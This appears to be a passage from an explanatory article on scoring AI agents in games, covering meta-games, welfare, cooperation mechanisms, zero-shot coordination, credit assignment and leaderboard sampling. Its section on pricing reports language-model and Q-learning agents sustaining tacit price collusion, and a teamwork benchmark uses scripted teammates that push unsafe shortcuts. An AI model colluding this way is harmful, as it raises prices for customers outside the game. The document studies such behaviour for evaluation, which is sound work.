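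The language effect is plausible, but the payoff results need more careful interpretation. The numbers in the game are penalties, so lower is better, but the paper also describes them as rewards. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku also confused penalties with rewards in Vietnamese at the smallest scale and tried to maximise its penalties. The paper's table for that scale also swaps the two unequal outcomes, which would remove the dilemma. This may be a misprint, but if the models were given that table, they were playing a different game. Asking each model to state the outcomes of a few cells before it plays would catch most such misunderstandings.

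### Whose payoff is the model maximising?

A model can understand the table and still not try to maximise its own payoff. Duan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 stayed silent because its training had made it care about morality or about the total for both players. In the mixed-interest table, whatever the column player does, the row player earns 3 more from a than from b, but the combined payoff is 3 higher with b. A model that maximises the total should therefore always choose b. An evaluator who assumes the model is selfish would give it a regret of 3 and a $\lambda$ of 0, the value for random choice.

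Something similar probably happened in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models that answered properly cooperated about 90% of the time, and their estimated $\lambda$ was 0. Cooperating may also have been in the models' own interest, because they didn't know when the game would end.

An evaluator can separate confusion from unselfishness by changing only the other player's payoffs. The row player's own payoffs are identical in the shared-interest and mixed-interest tables of the first section. A selfish model would choose a in both, while a model that maximises the total payoff would choose a in the first and b in the second. A model that switches this way has read the table and is responding to its partner's payoffs.

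These games measure how a model plays only if the recorded moves are its own. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software then filled in a move. In the bluffing game, this happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded an empty answer as defection, and the researchers praised Kimi K2's "strategic defection timing" in the first version of the study. In an auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer appeared to play perfectly. The researchers now count a move only if they can recover it from the model's raw answer. Under that rule, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stayed near 90% through the last round, whereas in the original records it fell to 76%.

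## What do equilibrium scores show when agents' interests partly conflict?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an evaluator needs only one side's payoff. Agents that negotiate a sale or set prices also affect how much there is to share, since they may reach a good deal, a poor one or none at all. An agent's own payoff doesn't measure this, so evaluators also look at how much the agents earn together and how they divide it.

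### Building the meta-game

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the agents, such as language models with particular prompts and settings.
2. Have every pair play the base game many times, including each agent against a copy of itself. If the roles differ, as they do for a buyer and a seller, each pair plays both ways round.
3. Average the two sides' payoffs separately and enter both in the table.
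4. Solve for an equilibrium, and state which one if there are several.
5. Report each agent's regret against the equilibrium, and the welfare and fairness of the equilibrium itself.

Ten agents with interchangeable roles make 55 pairings, including the ten self-play pairings that tournaments often leave out.

### A hard bargainer meets its copy

Suppose an accommodating agent, A, and a hard bargainer, H, earn these payoffs:

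| | A | H |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **H** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

H leads by 4 to 2 without self-play, but A leads by 2.5 to 2 when self-play is included and both opponents are equally likely, because two hard bargainers never reach a deal.

If the opponent is H with probability $h$, then A earns $3-h$ and H earns $4-4h$. These are equal at $h=1/3$, so at the symmetric equilibrium H has a weight of 1/3 and both agents earn 8/3, or about 2.67. The average joint payoff is about 5.33 out of a possible 6. All of the loss comes from the one match in nine where H meets H, since every other pairing produces 6.

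The game has two more Nash equilibria, in which one player always fields H and the other always fields A. These produce the full 6 but split it unfairly, 4 to 2. The symmetric equilibrium is fair but wastes some of the 6.

The choice of score matters just as much:

| | A | H |
|---|---|---|
| Average without self-play | 2 | 4 |
| Average with self-play | 2.5 | 2 |
| Payoff rating, symmetric Nash equilibrium | 2.67 | 2.67 |
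| Payoff rating, strictest CCE | 2 | 4 |
| Deviation rating | −0.5 | −1 |

The strictest CCE always pairs an A with an H, so its payoff rating gives the same result as the tournament without self-play. The deviation rating uses the same CCE but ranks H second, because a player who commits to H would face another H half the time.

### Measuring welfare and fairness

Welfare is the players' expected total payoff:

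$$W(\sigma)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\sum_p G_p(a)$$

The sum of the players' payoffs is only meaningful if the payoffs are in comparable units. Envy-freeness, a common test of fairness, avoids this problem. A division of items is envy-free if no player, judging by its own values, would rather have another player's share. Suppose one player values a book at 5 and a hat at 2, while the other values them at 6 and 8. Giving both items to the second player produces the highest total, 14, but the first player gets nothing and envies the second. Giving the first player the book and the second the hat lowers the total to 13, but neither player would swap.

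The rate of cooperation is a poor measure of welfare. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four language models played ten rounds of a public goods game. Players contributed tokens to a pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally among them. They could then pay to punish one another. When the models could send messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5.

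Madmoun and Lahlou explain that models that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Punishment must have lowered the average, because it takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished. Exploitation only moves tokens from one player to another, and higher contributions increase the total. When the pool quadrupled instead, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and the average payoff from 457.9 to 480.0.

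### Language models that bargain

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, applied the meta-game procedure to negotiations over a set of items that each side values in its own way. They compared nine variants of language models with reinforcement-learning agents and simple rule-based agents. After finding equilibria of the estimated game, they assessed the agents by regret, welfare and envy-freeness, and resampled the data to see how uncertain these measures were.

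OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the least exploitable. The Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against a rigid strategy called Tough. Adding strategic guidance to the prompts in stages reduced blatant mistakes.

These models are all old, but the result for Tough is still a good reason to include unpleasant opponents in the table. Matches between accommodating models would not show how they cope with an opponent that won't compromise. A low payoff against Tough doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, though. In the example above, A earns only 2 against H, but another H would earn 0, so conceding is the best response. It is fairer to compare an agent's payoff against Tough with the most that any agent could have earned against it.

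Agents' interests still conflict when the agents are more capable. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games between over 30 models, which allocated items, bargained over treaties or set a shared budget. It reports that more capable models raised the joint payoff but also took more from weaker opponents, so replacing a model with a stronger one did not reliably leave everyone at least as well off. Treaty bargaining was the most robust to differences in capability.

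A leaderboard that records only each model's own payoff gives the same credit to a model that creates 2 extra points and keeps them all as to one that takes 2 points from its partner.

### Pricing algorithms and collusion

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* asks whether firms would choose pricing algorithms that keep prices high. Two firms set prices repeatedly and can see each other's last price. The study measures collusion on a scale based on average profit per firm:

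$$\text{collusion index}=\frac{\bar r-\bar r^{N}}{\bar r^{M}-\bar r^{N}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the actual profit, $\bar r^{N}$ is the profit at the one-round equilibrium, and $\bar r^{M}$ is what the firms would earn if they set prices together as a monopoly. The index is 0% under full competition and 100% under full collusion.

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each price by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues had found that two Q-learners could learn to collude, but the learners used the same settings and needed about 1.5 million rounds. The meta-game instead matches algorithms that have not trained together and stops after 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

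Each agent combines a trained pricing policy with a learning speed. The researchers sorted the policies into three groups:

- **Less colluding** policies achieve little collusion even with their training partners.
- **Colluding** policies keep prices high with their training partners, but a well-chosen opponent can exploit them.
- **Robustly colluding** policies also earn high profits against an opponent that plays its best response.

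The researchers built 40 meta-games by drawing one policy for each type of agent and simulated each game from 100 starting prices. They used the equilibrium with the highest entropy.

| Costs of the two firms | Less colluding | Colluding | Robustly colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Both 0.8 | 23% | 25% | 53% |
| Unequal: the firm with cost 1 | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Unequal: the firm with cost 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

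When both costs are 1, this equilibrium has a collusion index of about 50%. A second equilibrium, in which both firms use a fast-learning colluding policy, reaches about 70%. Collusion is weaker when both costs are 0.8, because a lower cost makes undercutting more profitable.

With unequal costs, collusion does not last. The firm with lower costs gains most by competing, so it picks a less collusive policy. Calvano and colleagues found an index of 75.9% with an even larger difference in costs, but both of their firms used the same algorithm settings. Their experiment showed that collusion was possible, and the meta-game also tests whether each firm would want to use such an algorithm.

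The answer also depends on which agents are in the table. In another test, the researchers added policies that start with pessimistic estimates of future profit, consistent with little cooperation. A fast-learning colluding policy with optimistic estimates had the highest plain average, but it got no weight at the equilibrium because robust, pessimistic policies could exploit it. Those policies made up the entire equilibrium, and collusion fell.

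The researchers also tested six versions of GPT-5 mini, which differed in the advice and past games in their prompts. Each game lasted 50 rounds and allowed only four prices. Two versions earned close to the monopoly profit, and each was an equilibrium when both firms used it. One version's prompt included past games against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its opponent's last move, and advice to predict its rival's behavior and respond accordingly. The other's prompt included past games against a robustly colluding Q-learner and no advice.

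The version with neither past games nor advice usually charged the competitive price unless the game began with high prices. These results are therefore evidence that collusion can persist among models that have seen it work, but weaker evidence that a model would start colluding by itself. However, the version that had seen tit-for-tat could restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly offering them, so a price war may not end the risk of collusion.

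### Which rules restore cooperation?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four social dilemmas, games in which self-interest leads to an outcome that is worse for everyone. They were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game about trusting an investor, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers keep undercutting each other. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

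In the ordinary one-round games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time. It had the lowest average payoff. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points, so the results may not apply when a user does not specify a goal.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways. In their prisoner's dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

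- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. If both cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, cooperating earns 10 in total on average and defecting at once earns 7.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. In one version, they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them under a published plan. A good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect otherwise. Refusing to delegate then earns at most 1, while delegating together earns 2.
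- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. If each cooperator collects 2 from the other player, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| | All models equally common | After selection |
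|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually move to models that earn more. Model $i$'s share of the population, $x_i$, changes with its average payoff $u_i$ over 1,000 steps:

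$$x_i\;\leftarrow\;\frac{x_i\,e^{0.1u_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{0.1u_j}}$$

Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was. With one, it favoured cooperative models, because they now earned more.

Theory alone would not have predicted the large differences between mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support complete cooperation at an equilibrium, but in practice these mechanisms recovered between 23% and 80% of the possible gain. Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Mediation did less well because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

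The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the ranking of similar models. They also did not test agents designed to exploit the mechanisms, and leave this to future work.

### An equilibrium can be stable and bad

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every one of these mechanisms. If everyone else defects and rejects all contracts, one agent can't gain by behaving differently. Selection could therefore lead to a bad result if it started from a different population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, suppose some agents cooperate until their partner defects and the rest always defect. Their average payoffs per round are:

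| | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Defector** | 1.4 | 1 |

The conditional cooperators earn more only if they make up over a quarter of the population. Below that share, selection removes them and everyone ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of 2. All the surviving agents then have zero regret, so their scores would not reveal the lower payoff.

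Payoffs can also leave out the most important harm. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language models repeatedly decided whether to draw on a limited supply, such as electricity. An agent gains a point for drawing when the supply is sufficient or staying out when it is overloaded, and loses a point otherwise.

Neither regret nor total payoff can distinguish a working system from one that fails constantly. For example, three agents may share a supply that can serve only one. The supply is never overloaded if one agent always draws and the others stay out, but it is overloaded every round if two always draw and the third stays out. Both patterns are equilibria, and in both, one agent gains a point and the other two lose one each.

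In the experiments, larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson note that other conditions also varied between the two groups, so model size may not be the cause. Both groups did worse than a random rule in which each of three agents draws a third of the time, which overloads the system in 26% of rounds. But this rule is not an equilibrium, because a self-interested agent would always draw if the other two followed it. Drawing would succeed with probability 4/9, while staying out would gain a point with probability only 1/9.

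### Should exploitation and collusion count as skill?

A score that rewards an agent for winning more of the available money is useful to a seller who wants the best price. It is less useful to a marketplace operator, who wants good deals for both sides. In the first example, removing H from the table and solving the game again would raise the joint payoff at equilibrium from 5.33 to 6, so H lowers welfare even though it ties with A for first place.

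*CoopEval* may contain an example of this among real models. In the public goods game with contracts, everyone gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, the best of the six, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, the worst. The group can't average more than 1.5 each, so when one player gets more than that, another gets less. After selection, the Qwen model's payoff fell to 1.47. Deviation ratings put Claude in a tie for the best average rank, ahead of the Qwen model. Both averages were very uncertain, but a buyer who looked only at the average payoffs before selection would have chosen a model whose advantage depended on generous partners.

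Removing an agent and solving the game again would not catch collusion. Without the colluding pricing algorithms, the firms' total profit would fall, so the test would count those algorithms as good for welfare. Collusion harms the customers, but their payoffs are not in the table.

An evaluator can account for harm to outsiders by recording the effect on them in every cell of the payoff table, without making them players. Suppose collusion raises each of two firms' profits from 2 to 3 but costs customers 4. The firms gain 2 in total, so the net effect is a loss of 2. The equilibrium stays the same because the firms still care only about profit, but the welfare figure now includes the customers' loss.

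A general preference for cooperative agents would make the problem worse. The threat of future retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can also sustain high prices, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Ranking agents by joint payoff alone would favour A, even though anyone who used A against H would get 2 while H got 4. It is better to publish an agent's own payoff, the joint payoff and the effect on outsiders separately, because a seller, a marketplace operator and a competition regulator would each weigh them differently.

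## How are agents scored when they share a goal?

When agents share a goal, every player gets the same payoff, so nobody can gain at a partner's expense. They can still fail together by following different conventions. Suppose that two card-playing programs can communicate only by hinting at a colour. One program, Newest, uses the hint to mean "play your newest card". The other, Oldest, uses it to mean "play your oldest card". The team scores 1 if the right card is played and 0 otherwise:

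| | Newest | Oldest |
|---|---|---|
| **Newest** | 1 | 0 |
| **Oldest** | 0 | 1 |

Each program is perfect with a copy of itself and useless with the other. The first result is its self-play score and the second is its cross-play score. Let $J(i,j)$ be the team's average score when agent $i$ takes the first seat and agent $j$ the second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both seatings and then over all $n$ agents:

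$$XP(i,j)=\tfrac12\big(J(i,j)+J(j,i)\big),\qquad \overline{SP}=\frac1n\sum_i XP(i,i),\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}XP(i,j)$$

Here $\overline{SP}$ is 1 and $\overline{XP}$ is 0. A large gap between them means the agents depend on conventions that their partners don't share.

### Perfect partners that cannot work together

The best-known case comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with each of four methods. The simplest was SAD, the leading learning method for Hanabi at the time.

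| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, but the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

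Other-Play discourages such private codes by shuffling interchangeable labels, such as the card colours, differently for each player during training. Hu and colleagues explain the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained with itself settles on one of the nine, but two such agents trained separately will match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The tenth lever is the better choice because it is the only one both strangers can single out without talking.

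The researchers also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. The teams averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so doing well with similar agents did not mean it could play well with people.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a ranking reversal in three-player Hanabi. Other-Play outscores the paper's own method in self-play, 23.98 to 20.52, but scores lower in cross-play, 17.36 to 20.41. Both do badly with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players, and there Other-Play trails by only 12.18 to 13.10.

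Most researchers create unfamiliar partners by running one training program with different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this makes the test too easy. They built 22 versions of Other-Play with different programming details, trained agents with each on Yokai, another cooperative game, and kept the 11 versions whose agents did well enough in self-play. The agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that programming details matter little, but the test included no partners trained with methods other than Other-Play. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings hold with real people, and describes a planned study with 100 participants.

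### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models can usually talk to their partners, so they can agree on conventions as they go, but they don't always do so. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models a small maze to solve, with about half of the map hidden from each. Most of the 32 models did much worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Conventions can clash even in self-play. In one failure between two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave coordinates as row and column while the other used column and row.

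Scores also depended on which agent spoke first. On a scale where 1 is a complete solution, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Averaging the two into a single cross-play score would give about 0.70 and hide the difference. Davidson and colleagues found that when o3 spoke first, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing information, but when it spoke second, it tended to imitate its partner's looser style.

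Mixed teams of language models don't seem to collapse as the trained Hanabi agents did. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found that Hanabi teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. This result covers one combination of models, with ten games for each team size. All of these scores are far below the 24 that specialised agents reach in self-play.

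*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 240 tasks. Each model worked first alone with all the facts, then in a team with a well-behaved scripted teammate, and finally in a team where the scripted teammate caused a problem, such as pushing for an unsafe shortcut or failing to mention a crucial fact. Only tasks that a model could solve alone counted towards its score, and a program checked the outcome of every run.

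The scores fell by 20.2 to 46.6 points when the teammate caused a problem. The best result was 82.2 out of 100, from Gemini 4 Argon with high reasoning effort. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. The overall score is the average over eight kinds of problem, three of which appear here with the models' default settings:

| | Overall | Sharing information | Handling conflict | Taking over a cheater's work |
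|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 94 | 30 | 98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 91 | 16 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 92 | 8 | 64 |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.6 | 24 | 45 | 86 |

The script makes the comparison fair by giving every model the same difficult teammate. But the overall ranking depends on how common each kind of teammate is. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Grok 4.7 by 15 points overall, yet Grok does better with teammates who press for their own share of a deal and with work that a cheater left behind. A company that mostly faces those two problems should prefer Grok.

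### Dividing the credit

A team's score doesn't show how much each member contributed. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together, offers the Shapley value as an answer. Let $v(C)$ be the value that a group $C$ can achieve. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in value when it joins. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. With two members it is

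$$\phi_i=\tfrac12\Big[v(\{i\})+\big(v(\{1,2\})-v(\{j\})\big)\Big]$$

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to pairs of language models that each held part of a puzzle. Neither model could solve its part alone, so the researchers set each model's individual value to the score of two copies of it working together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a value of 0.869 and GPT-4.1 nano had 0.352. Together they scored 0.731 when Sonnet spoke first.

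| | Credit for joining first | Credit for joining second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.379 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.352 | −0.138 | 0.107 |

The Shapley values add up to the pair's score. GPT-4.1 nano's credit for joining second is negative because the mixed pair did worse than two copies of Sonnet.

Sun and colleagues also report that every model's Shapley value was below its individual value. This had to happen, however the models performed together. A model's Shapley value is lower than its individual value whenever the pair scores less than the two individual values combined. Those values added up to more than 1 in every pair, and no pair can score more than 1.

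### Swapping one model for another in Werewolf

The Shapley value is awkward for Werewolf, because nobody can play the game with half the seats empty. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead asked what happens when one model takes another's seat. They treated the models that fill a role, such as the two werewolves, as a team. $V(C)$ is the share of its games that team $C$ won. If $\mathcal C_a$ is the set of teams that include model $a$, the **substitution index** for replacing $a$ with $b$ is

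$$S(a,b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C_a|}\sum_{C\in\mathcal C_a}\Big[V\big((C\setminus\{a\})\cup\{b\}\big)-V(C)\Big]$$

A positive index means teams do better with $b$. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts the researchers' explanation of the sign.) If a model fills two seats on a team, only one of those seats goes to another model.

Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the average result in every role. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 were also strong replacements, except when they replaced Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally weak, and the results for the two Claude models depended on the role. The overall pattern closely matches the main Werewolf ranking, so the index adds little evidence that teamwork is a separate skill.

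For two of the four roles, it couldn't have added any, because a Seer or Doctor team has only one member and the index is just the difference between two models' win rates in that role. In larger teams, averaging can hide a clash of conventions. Suppose two werewolves win 60% of their games if both are model A or both are model B, but 40% if there is one of each. Replacing an A with a B lowers the win rate by 20 points in an all-A team and raises it by 20 points in a mixed team. These changes average to an index of 0, even though the choice of partner matters a great deal.

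### Why the pairs could not be ranked

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried to rank the 28 possible pairs of eight models directly. One pair beat another if both its members were on the winning side and both members of the other were on the losing side.

The results were inconclusive. The pairs' Elo ratings ranged from 0 to 231, with an average gap of less than 9 points between consecutively ranked pairs, and the top three pairs tied under Copeland's voting method. The researchers suggest that missing data may partly explain this, since 368 of the 756 entries in the table of wins were zero.

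However, 336 of those 368 zeros come from the rules of the comparison. Two pairs that share a model can never face each other, because that model can't be on both sides. Only 32 of the other 420 entries (about 8%) were zero, and some of these may mean that one pair never beat the other. More games would therefore fill few of the gaps.

The rule also excludes the most useful comparisons. To learn whether Gemini 3 Pro works better with GPT-5.2 or with Claude Opus 4.5, an evaluator would compare those two pairs, but the rule excludes this comparison because both pairs include Gemini 3 Pro. A more direct method would be to compare how often each pair wins when its members are on the same side, with the same roles and similar opponents.

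### What an equilibrium adds

An equilibrium can show which conventions are stable. Suppose we add a third program, Literal, to the opening example. It uses hints only for what they literally say, so it scores a little lower but works with everyone:

| | Newest | Oldest | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newest** | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Oldest** | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Literal** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each program paired with a copy of itself is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. Knowing this helps a team that has already chosen a program, but it doesn't tell a newcomer which one to use. Literal ranks last in self-play but first in cross-play, where it scores 0.8 and the others score 0.4.

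The best program depends on the partners. If a share $x$ of them are Newest and the rest are Oldest, Newest averages $x$, Oldest averages $1-x$ and Literal averages 0.8. Literal is therefore best when $x$ is between 20% and 80%, and outside that range the best program is the one most partners use. Deviation ratings, which scored the two driving conventions equally earlier, don't provide $x$ either.

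Letting another player choose the partners doesn't solve the problem. *The Convention Gap* (2026) pairs seven rule-based Hanabi programs with one another. The program Flawed averages 0.2 points over all its games, while the best, Piers, averages 13.4. A player choosing partners to lower scores would always pick Flawed, so every program would score close to 0. A player that shared the agents' goal would pair Piers with a copy of itself, which scores 17.6, and would never test how Piers plays with other programs.

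An equilibrium is more informative when the strategies are training methods. Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, another can do no better than to use it too, provided that neither can tell the interchangeable options apart. This is good advice for developers who expect each other to reason the same way, but it doesn't apply when a partner already has habits, as the members of the board game club did.

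Research on ad hoc teamwork, meaning cooperation with unfamiliar partners, makes the choice of partners explicit. An agent's score is its average over a stated distribution $P$ of partners:

$$J(i)=\sum_j P(j)\,J(i,j)$$

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, weights every test partner equally, as is usual. Its developers point out that researchers often invent their own partners, which makes results from different papers impossible to compare. The library provides a common set of partners for three games, including Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. The developers found that no training method was consistently best.

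The library also adjusts for weak partners by dividing each score by the best known score with the same partner. A score of 8 with a partner who allows at most 10 becomes 0.8, and a score of 1.8 with one who allows at most 2 becomes 0.9. The true maximum is usually unknown, and the developers found that the standard estimate is often too low, which makes agents look better than they are.

The evaluator would still have to choose $P$ even if the adjustment were perfect. A company that will run only copies of one model should put all of $P$'s weight on those copies, which makes self-play the right score. A company whose model will work with customers' agents needs to estimate which agents those customers use.

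## How far can a score be trusted when data are noisy and opponents are missing?

Eight models can fill the eight seats of a Werewolf game in $8^8$, or 16,777,216, ways. No evaluator can test them all, so every large payoff table relies on shortcuts.

Symmetry reduces the number of line-ups to test. If all seats were interchangeable, only the number of copies of each model would matter, and 6,435 line-ups would remain. In Werewolf, only seats with the same role are interchangeable, such as two villagers' seats, which leaves 760,320 line-ups. Even if no line-up were repeated, Game Arena's 31,472 games would cover only about 4% of these.

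Averaging by role shrinks the problem much further. Game Arena needs only 32 win rates, one for each model in each role, and each model plays the Seer in about 3,900 games. However, as the Werewolf results showed earlier, the averaged table no longer records which models do well against which opponents.

Sampling error falls slowly as more games are played, whatever the table's size. It takes 100 games to estimate a win rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, and 10,000 to get within 1 point.

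### Spending games where they matter

Many of these games are wasted on pairs whose order is already obvious. The Game Arena leaderboard of November 2026 uses a scheduler that cuts such games. Plomecka and colleagues start with a target of $T$ games for each pair of models in each seating order. After each batch of results, the scheduler fits Elo-type ratings and calculates its confidence $q$ that the higher-rated model of a pair really is the stronger one:

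$$q=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt V}\right),\qquad T_{\text{new}}=\big\lfloor(1-x^3)\,T\big\rfloor,\qquad x=\frac{q-0.95}{0.05}$$

Here $d$ is the rating difference, $V$ is its estimated variance, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $x$ is set to 0 when $q$ is below 0.95. A target of 100 games stays unchanged until the confidence passes 95%, then falls to 78 at 98% and 48 at 99%.

Across ten games and 39 models, the scheduler played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, a 61.7% reduction that cut the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. In the two team games, the software counted each match as four results, so it reached a high confidence level too early. Correcting this would lower the overall reduction in matches to 53.3% at worst. The percentage also depends on the original targets, which the researchers set by judgement.

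The method was checked on an older chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. In 200 replays of the records, the scheduler stopped after 1,462 games on average and always found the same top five as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly found them in only 54.5% of the replays.

This is a good way to save money on an Elo ranking, but it is riskier when the payoff table will be used to compute an equilibrium. The scheduler's confidence estimates come from a model that assumes there are no cycles. Suppose A's results against everyone else put it 400 points above C, but C beats A 60% of the time. In the chess replay, pairs that far apart played an average of 2.4 games before the scheduler stopped them, so the evaluator would have almost no data on the one result that creates a cycle.

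The choice of games can also shift an Elo rating. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back under the scheduler. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings. A model's strength varies from game to game, so its rating depends on its mix of close and lopsided matches. Replacing the random results with their expected values hardly changed the gap, so more matches chosen in the same way would not remove it.

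Another scheduler, described in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, samples in rounds and stops sampling a payoff once its estimate is good enough for finding the equilibria, which suits a meta-game better. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) compares ranking methods that choose which agents and tasks to sample next. Elo reliably reduced the ranking error despite its known faults, but Soft Condorcet Optimization, a method from voting theory, did significantly better on real Atari results.

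### When a small error moves all the weight

Suppose A beats B with probability $0.5+e$, and the payoff is the win rate minus one half. The equilibrium gives all the weight to A if $e$ is positive and to B if $e$ is negative. At $e=0.01$, B has a mass rating of 0 and a payoff rating of −0.01. At $e=-0.01$, B has a mass rating of 1 and a payoff rating of 0. A change of 0.02 in the win probability therefore moves B's mass rating from one extreme to the other but its payoff rating by only 0.01.

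Ordinary sampling error can cause this. If A's true win rate against B is 51%, A will still finish behind B in about a quarter of 1,000-game matches. The payoff rating is therefore safer to publish, though it can jump too, as one did in the earlier three-agent example.

Noise can also create cycles, which spread weight to agents that should not receive it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in the full Werewolf data of 31,472 games. They then drew random samples from those games, with replacement, and counted the cycles in each. Samples of 31,472 games had 0.047 cycles on average, and samples of 1,000 games had 2.048. An evaluation based on only 1,000 games would probably have reported a cycle that the full data do not support.

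The same resampling, called the bootstrap, gives the confidence intervals for Game Arena's ratings. The evaluator draws a new set of games from the old one, recalculates the payoffs, solves for the equilibrium again, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratings form the interval. This way, the evaluator doesn't have to derive a formula for how an error in one win rate affects the equilibrium, which would be very hard.

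However, the evaluator has to resample the right unit. Poker hands within a match are related because the models remember earlier hands, so Game Arena resamples whole matches. When Plomecka and colleagues counted each team match as four separate results, the average interval shrank from 13.8 to 12.7 Elo points, although they had no new data.

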